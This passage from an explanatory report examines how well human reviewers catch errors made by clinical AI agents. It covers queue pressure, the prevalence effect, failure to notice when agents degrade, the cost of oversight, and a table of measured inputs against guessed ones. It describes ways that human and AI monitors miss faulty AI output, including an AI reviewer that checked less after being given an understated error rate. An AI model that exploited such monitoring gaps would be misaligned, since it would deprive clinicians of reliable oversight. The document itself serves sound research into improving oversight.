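A busy reviewer may also have good reason to check less. Each extra minute on one case delays all the others, so in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer raises the level of risk at which a case gets any attention as the queue grows. In one simulation, as risky drafts became more common and the queue lengthened, this threshold rose from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%, so the reviewer let through drafts that would have been checked earlier.

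Evidence from real work also suggests that less time means worse review. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a framework for radiologists, cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that emergency reports needed fewer corrections on night shifts, when radiologists handled about 20 reports an hour instead of 26, but the difference was not statistically significant.

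The result for sign-off depends heavily on how much speed increases misses. In the invented example, the sign-off reviewer works five times as fast as the others. If misses start at 20% and rise by a quarter with each doubling of speed, they reach about 34% at that pace. Sign-off would then catch 66% of errors and come almost level with escalation. Lijo's illustrative search curve predicts a 33% catch rate at two minutes, which would leave sign-off far behind. Neither figure comes from people checking a multi-agent system, so the assumed 40% could easily be wrong in either direction.

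The rarity of errors may lower the catch rate separately from speed. In the example, 5% of the cases at sign-off are wrong, compared with 17% of escalated cases and 25% of disagreements. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

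Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal workload. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session.

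A second reviewer does not always solve the problem, and majority votes help only when the voters usually recognise the error. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

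The prevalence effect does not always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was easy. Finding omissions in an agent's draft is probably more like the hard searches, though none of these studies tested people reading text from AI agents.

Attempts to counter the effect have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images, one in five of which showed a cancerous cell. People missed fewer cancerous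 cells but raised more false alarms if their feedback came from a set in which half the images showed one.

For the clinic, this suggests giving doctors short practice sessions with many faulty drafts and immediate answers. Planting a few errors in the daily queue may not have the same effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image.

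Reviewers may also fail to notice when the agents get worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. The physicians' trust fell somewhat, but a clinic could not rely on them to report a change in p.

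An outdated belief about p can then reduce checking. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked another AI's drafts for errors in nine figures. When its instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. When given the true rate, it let none through. People may react differently, but a clinic can avoid the risk by telling reviewers the measured error rates whenever it changes its agents.

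### McKinsey's figure for the cost of oversight

Human review may account for most of the cost of running agents. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide for business leaders, reports that human oversight took 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using a model, took 20–25%. The opinion piece in The Business Times that called for oversight to be measured cites the 70–75% figure.

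The guide does not name a bank, give a sample size or explain how it calculated the shares. It also leaves out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost must be lower. McKinsey also says it would expect risk and other experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers, but that estimate is for a different task and does not explain the 70–75%.

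To judge whether it spends too much on review, a bank needs to know what each review costs and how much harm it prevents. Oversight's share of variable costs would not show this, even if accurate. Suppose oversight costs 72 units, tokens cost 23 and other variable costs are 5. If the price of tokens halves, oversight's share rises from 72% to 81%, although the bank pays its reviewers the same amount. McKinsey's figure is a useful warning that cheap models can still need expensive supervision, but it does not give a value for c.

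### Measured inputs and guesses

For most terms in the rule, researchers have measured something similar in another setting. The table separates that evidence from the assumptions in the 1,000-case example.

| Input | What researchers have measured | What the example guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | Error rates on test questions and in samples of clinical records | 25 errors in each risk group |
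| Catch rate (h) | 13.6% of planted dangerous commands in software; 4 of 12 wrong triage answers | 40% under sign-off, 80% elsewhere |
| Wrong-override rate (f) | 0 of 8 correct triage answers; physicians' edits worsened 13 of 60 g-AMIE notes | 1% under sign-off, 3% elsewhere |
| Shared errors | How often models choose the same wrong answer on test questions | 10 of 25 in each group |
| Reach of the escalation rule | Red alerts at Penda covered about one in six diagnostic errors | Every high-risk case |
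| Harm (L and M) | Some patient outcomes, but no common scale of harm | 10 units or 1, with M equal to L |
| Cost (c) | Review times for particular tasks | Two or ten minutes, with no charge for waiting |

The measured catch rates vary too much to transfer from one job to another. The g-AMIE figure is an imperfect measure of wrong overrides, because an edit can make a note worse without turning a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Utah's agreement rates do not measure p, because a doctor can agree with a mistake.

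Reviewers' confidence cannot replace measurement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced faulty code with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident while missing these faults. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

A clinic can replace the most important guesses with its own numbers with fairly little effort. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers accept known errors, how often they change correct outputs, how long they take, and how many cases they cannot resolve. It is sensible to start with the catch rate at sign-off because it affects the ranking so much. If the doctor caught 12 of 30 planted errors, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. That would rule out the 67% that sign-off needs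 to match escalation in the example, provided that the planted errors resembled real ones and the doctor reading escalated cases caught 80% of errors.
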